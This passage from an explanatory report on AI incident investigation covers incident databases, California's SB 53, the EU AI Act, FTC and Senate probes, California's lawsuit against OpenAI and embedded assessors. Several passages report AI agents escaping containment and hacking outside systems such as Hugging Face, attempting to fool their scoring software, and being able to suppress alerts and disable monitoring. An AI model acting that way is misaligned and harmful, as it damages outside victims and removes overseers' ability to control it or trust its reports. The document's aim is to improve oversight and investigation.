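The claim was also less surprising than Anthropic's. In 2025, Dan Tentler had doubted that attackers could get such reliable work out of a model. By November 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already told Forlini that autonomous attacks were becoming more common. Google also anticipated the complaint that the attackers had invented nothing new. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said they were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. TrendAI had similarly said of Japan that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

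The lack of criticism is therefore weak evidence that the claim is right. Outsiders may have found the claim plausible or had too little to examine, and the report was still new. The victims could confirm the break-ins if they came forward. Other AI companies might be best able to check whether a human was involved, because exploit_agent used leading commercial models as well as models on the attackers' own machines. If those companies kept the transcripts, they could see what instructions their models received and whether anyone was still typing when the attacks began.

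## Who records, investigates and rules on AI incidents

Google can't make other AI companies hand over the transcripts that might show whether a person was directing exploit_agent. Courts and regulators can sometimes compel such evidence, but they work slowly and often in private. They also decide whether a company broke the law, which doesn't settle whether an attack was the first of its kind. Incident databases are quicker and open to everyone, but their operators can't compel anyone to provide evidence.

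### What a database entry means

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a link to an article or document. Editors review each submission and either attach it to an existing incident or open a new one. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, whether to people, property or the environment. Because the harm need only be alleged, editors can open an entry without establishing that it happened or that AI caused it.

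Anthropic's espionage case is Incident 1263, titled "Chinese State-Linked Operator (GTG-1002) Reportedly Uses Claude Code for Autonomous Cyber Espionage". "Reportedly" correctly marks the use of Claude Code as a claim, but the title presents the operator's link to China as fact, although it is only Anthropic's attribution. "Autonomous" is also stronger than the description from Anthropic's Jacob Klein, who called the operation "not fully automatic".

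The entry lists 34 reports, but Anthropic is still the only source for the break-ins, so the count measures press coverage. One of the 34 is the Ars Technica article in which Dan Tentler refused to believe the claim, so articles that dispute an incident count the same as those that support it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's monitor is less reliable, because an AI system writes its summaries. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped controlled environments, but only OpenAI's did. Because the monitor works from news stories, it will repeat their mistakes.

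METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for it. Most of these incidents would probably never have reached a database that depends on press coverage. But readers have to trust METR's descriptions, and METR had to rely on what the companies chose to provide.

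### Reporting laws

Two laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the EU reports. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

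| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Death or injury after someone gets at a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
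| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a body such as the police in an emergency | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days for a first report, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
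| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027; the reports are exempt from public records requests | No automatic publication |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the clause on deception, and somebody would have to argue that the agents' attempts to fool their scoring software showed a greater risk of catastrophe. An espionage campaign like GTG-1002 would not qualify unless it led to injuries or very large losses. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) pointed out in August that lawmakers had yet to work out how to handle serious test incidents that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

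The European definition is broader, but people could dispute whether "serious harm to property" covers a break-in where the damage was mostly stolen credentials and servers that had to be rebuilt. The code explicitly mentions cybersecurity breaches, so the duty is clearer for the companies that signed it.

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, which limits what any deadline can achieve. Claude broke into an outsider's machine in January 2026, and nobody at Anthropic recognised it until August. A company that rarely checks its transcripts will have little to report and may still be obeying the law. The reporting duty also doesn't help when an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, because the developer never learns of the attack.

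Even a prompt and honest report gives officials only the developer's version of events. California's yearly summaries might eventually show how common serious incidents are, but their totals are anonymised, so outsiders will have trouble using them to check a particular claim.

### The FTC and the Senate

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency sent its demands on 14 October.

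The contents of the FTC's subpoenas are less certain, because Curi's account of them comes from one unnamed person. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) repeats that person's account that the demands are more than 50 pages long and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC told Anthropic executives on 26 October to testify.

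Asking for both incident records and marketing lets the FTC compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. The records could include internal accounts of incidents that no outsider has seen. But the companies' answers are confidential, and the public usually learns what is in them only if the agency sues or settles. The FTC also has little reason to decide how much of an attack an AI carried out, unless a company misled its customers about it.

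Senators have asked for similar information in public. Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI's Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Richard Blumenthal wrote separately and set a deadline of 24 September. A letter with that deadline, presumably his, asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and to say whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see (Capitol Releases, 2026).

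A letter like this doesn't compel an answer, although a committee can follow it with a subpoena. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Hawley's subcommittee at a hearing on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Witnesses at such hearings often work for the AI companies, as Anthropic's Logan Graham did, or depend on them for access, as Painter did.

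### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

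California's complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If they did, this is strong evidence that such incidents are common, because the officials had no reason to exaggerate. But the figure comes from the state's account of what they said, and "lost control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden website to a break-in. It also can't be compared directly with METR's 44 incidents, because METR counted agents acting against their users' intentions and covered four companies.

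The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. This is the state's account, but it shows that investigators who issue a subpoena don't necessarily get the evidence they ask for.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had found. The company also pointed to its technical report and a "separate independent report" that it said it had "commissioned and published". It presumably meant the August investigation by METR and Redwood. Describing that report as "commissioned" was awkward because some readers had already questioned its independence.

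If the case goes ahead, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. That could reveal what OpenAI left out of its reports, such as the full prompt it gave the agents and why staff let the test continue on 27 June after noticing suspicious traffic. A judge may keep some of this evidence secret, and a settlement could end the case before a trial makes the rest public.

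The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, so the amount depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The court could rule on all of this without deciding whether the Hugging Face attack was a first.

### The European Commission

The European Commission's case is at an earlier stage. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 14 October 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information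 and was assessing the replies.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. These powers could produce better evidence than the FTC's, because an evaluation of the model might show whether it would attack outsiders again. But OpenAI deactivated the prototype that accounted for most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so the AI Office may have nothing to test.

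The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached. OpenAI could say that its prototype never went on the market and that it meant to test only within its own network. The Commission could answer that the agents ended up in the real world anyway, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was not just a research prototype. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

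The companies may also have an argument about timing, because the attack on Hugging Face ended three weeks before the AI Office could enforce the rules.

A formal decision would settle whether the companies had met their duties under the Act. To reach one, officials would probably have to establish what the agents did and what staff knew at the time, and the companies could challenge those findings in the EU's courts. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, so much of the evidence might never become public.

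### Assessors inside the companies

Official inquiries start after an incident. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside the companies, where they might see the evidence much sooner than official investigators would.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get access similar to its own employees', and compared the six to examiners who work inside banks. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, noted that the arrangement raised questions about independence and transparency. Unlike bank examiners, who work for the government and don't need an invitation, METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

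The terms are still a clear improvement. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't stop METR publishing. Under the previous terms it could also stop publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report. They stated that the company had made no redactions and that its feedback had not changed their conclusions. METR puts a statement like this at the top of such reviews, so readers can at least learn whether the company removed anything important.

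OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed scope and can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees.

Two of the assessors have described their work in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine their own controls during training, testing or internal use. Apollo can say publicly what it was not allowed to see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

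On 12 September, Altman had pledged to give outsiders employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that the pilot fell short of this, but he praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge.

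None of these teams is there mainly to investigate incidents, but Apollo's work on internal use could easily uncover one. An assessor already working inside the company can ask for records before staff have chosen which ones to show. But an assessor whose scope covers only training or test design may have no right to follow up a suspicious log.

The records may also be incomplete. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI had found its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. METR argued in October that companies should therefore protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. That would help every investigator, because investigators can't obtain records that were never made, even with a court order.

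### What a full investigation would need

A transcript can show what an agent did without showing why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action does not prove that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a benign reason. It adds that researchers who looked more closely at worrying cases have mostly found such a reason. After the PyPI attack, however, Anthropic's later experiments led it to judge Claude more harshly. Both are good reasons to investigate further before deciding what an incident means.

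In July METR published a list of what outside investigators would need to do this. As The Decoder summarised it, they should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the test environment
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar behaviour

For the deepest investigations, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behaviour changed. The retraining would make this much more expensive. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested shorter ones to establish the basic facts first. In August, Wijk and colleagues got transcripts and interviews from OpenAI, but could not rerun the prototype or investigate its training.

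When access is voluntary, the company under investigation sets the limits on what investigators can examine. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the August inquiry to a plane crash in which the manufacturer decided what investigators could examine, and said the public would be furious. Fortune (2026), which reported his remark, called for a regulator that could force companies to hand over evidence.

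The usual model for an AI incident investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. It can subpoena evidence and publishes its own findings on the probable cause. Manufacturers help with the technical work but don't write the conclusions. The NTSB can't fine anybody, and courts can't use its probable-cause findings in lawsuits for damages. Neither California nor the European Commission separates finding the cause from punishing those responsible in this way.

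CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers SB 813, a California bill to create a system of independent verification organisations. They would check AI companies' work, which is closer to auditing than to accident investigation.

Confidentiality is the easiest objection to answer. Training data and methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and staff who change companies could take them to a competitor. But aviation investigators already handle trade secrets, and OpenAI's rules for its assessors include a cooling-off period. A company can reasonably ask to keep a training method out of a published report, but it has a much weaker case for hiding the method from investigators trying to find out whether that method caused an attack.

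Security is a more serious problem. Transcripts of a break-in can contain working attack methods, live credentials and victims' private data, and every outsider who gets a copy becomes another target. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Investigators could reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, but the company then controls their computers and their time.

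The hardest objection to a powerful investigator is that it might discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic voluntarily searched 481 million transcripts, and its findings are now part of the European inquiry. OpenAI's officials reportedly told California about more than 80 incidents, and the number appeared in a lawsuit against the company. Another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to search.

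A legal duty to report incidents only partly solves this, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. In aviation, NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other workers, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system might encourage AI companies to report near misses, but leniency would be harder to justify when an outsider has been hacked. Lawmakers could also require companies to keep and search their test transcripts, so that they couldn't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

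An air-accident model also works only if somebody knows there has been a crash. Two of Anthropic's first three victims had noticed nothing until the company contacted them, so an AI investigator would often depend on the company to report an incident. The investigator would have little to examine when criminals run the AI themselves. For an attack like JADEPUFFER, the best chance of learning what the operator typed is for the police to seize the operator's machines before anyone wipes them.
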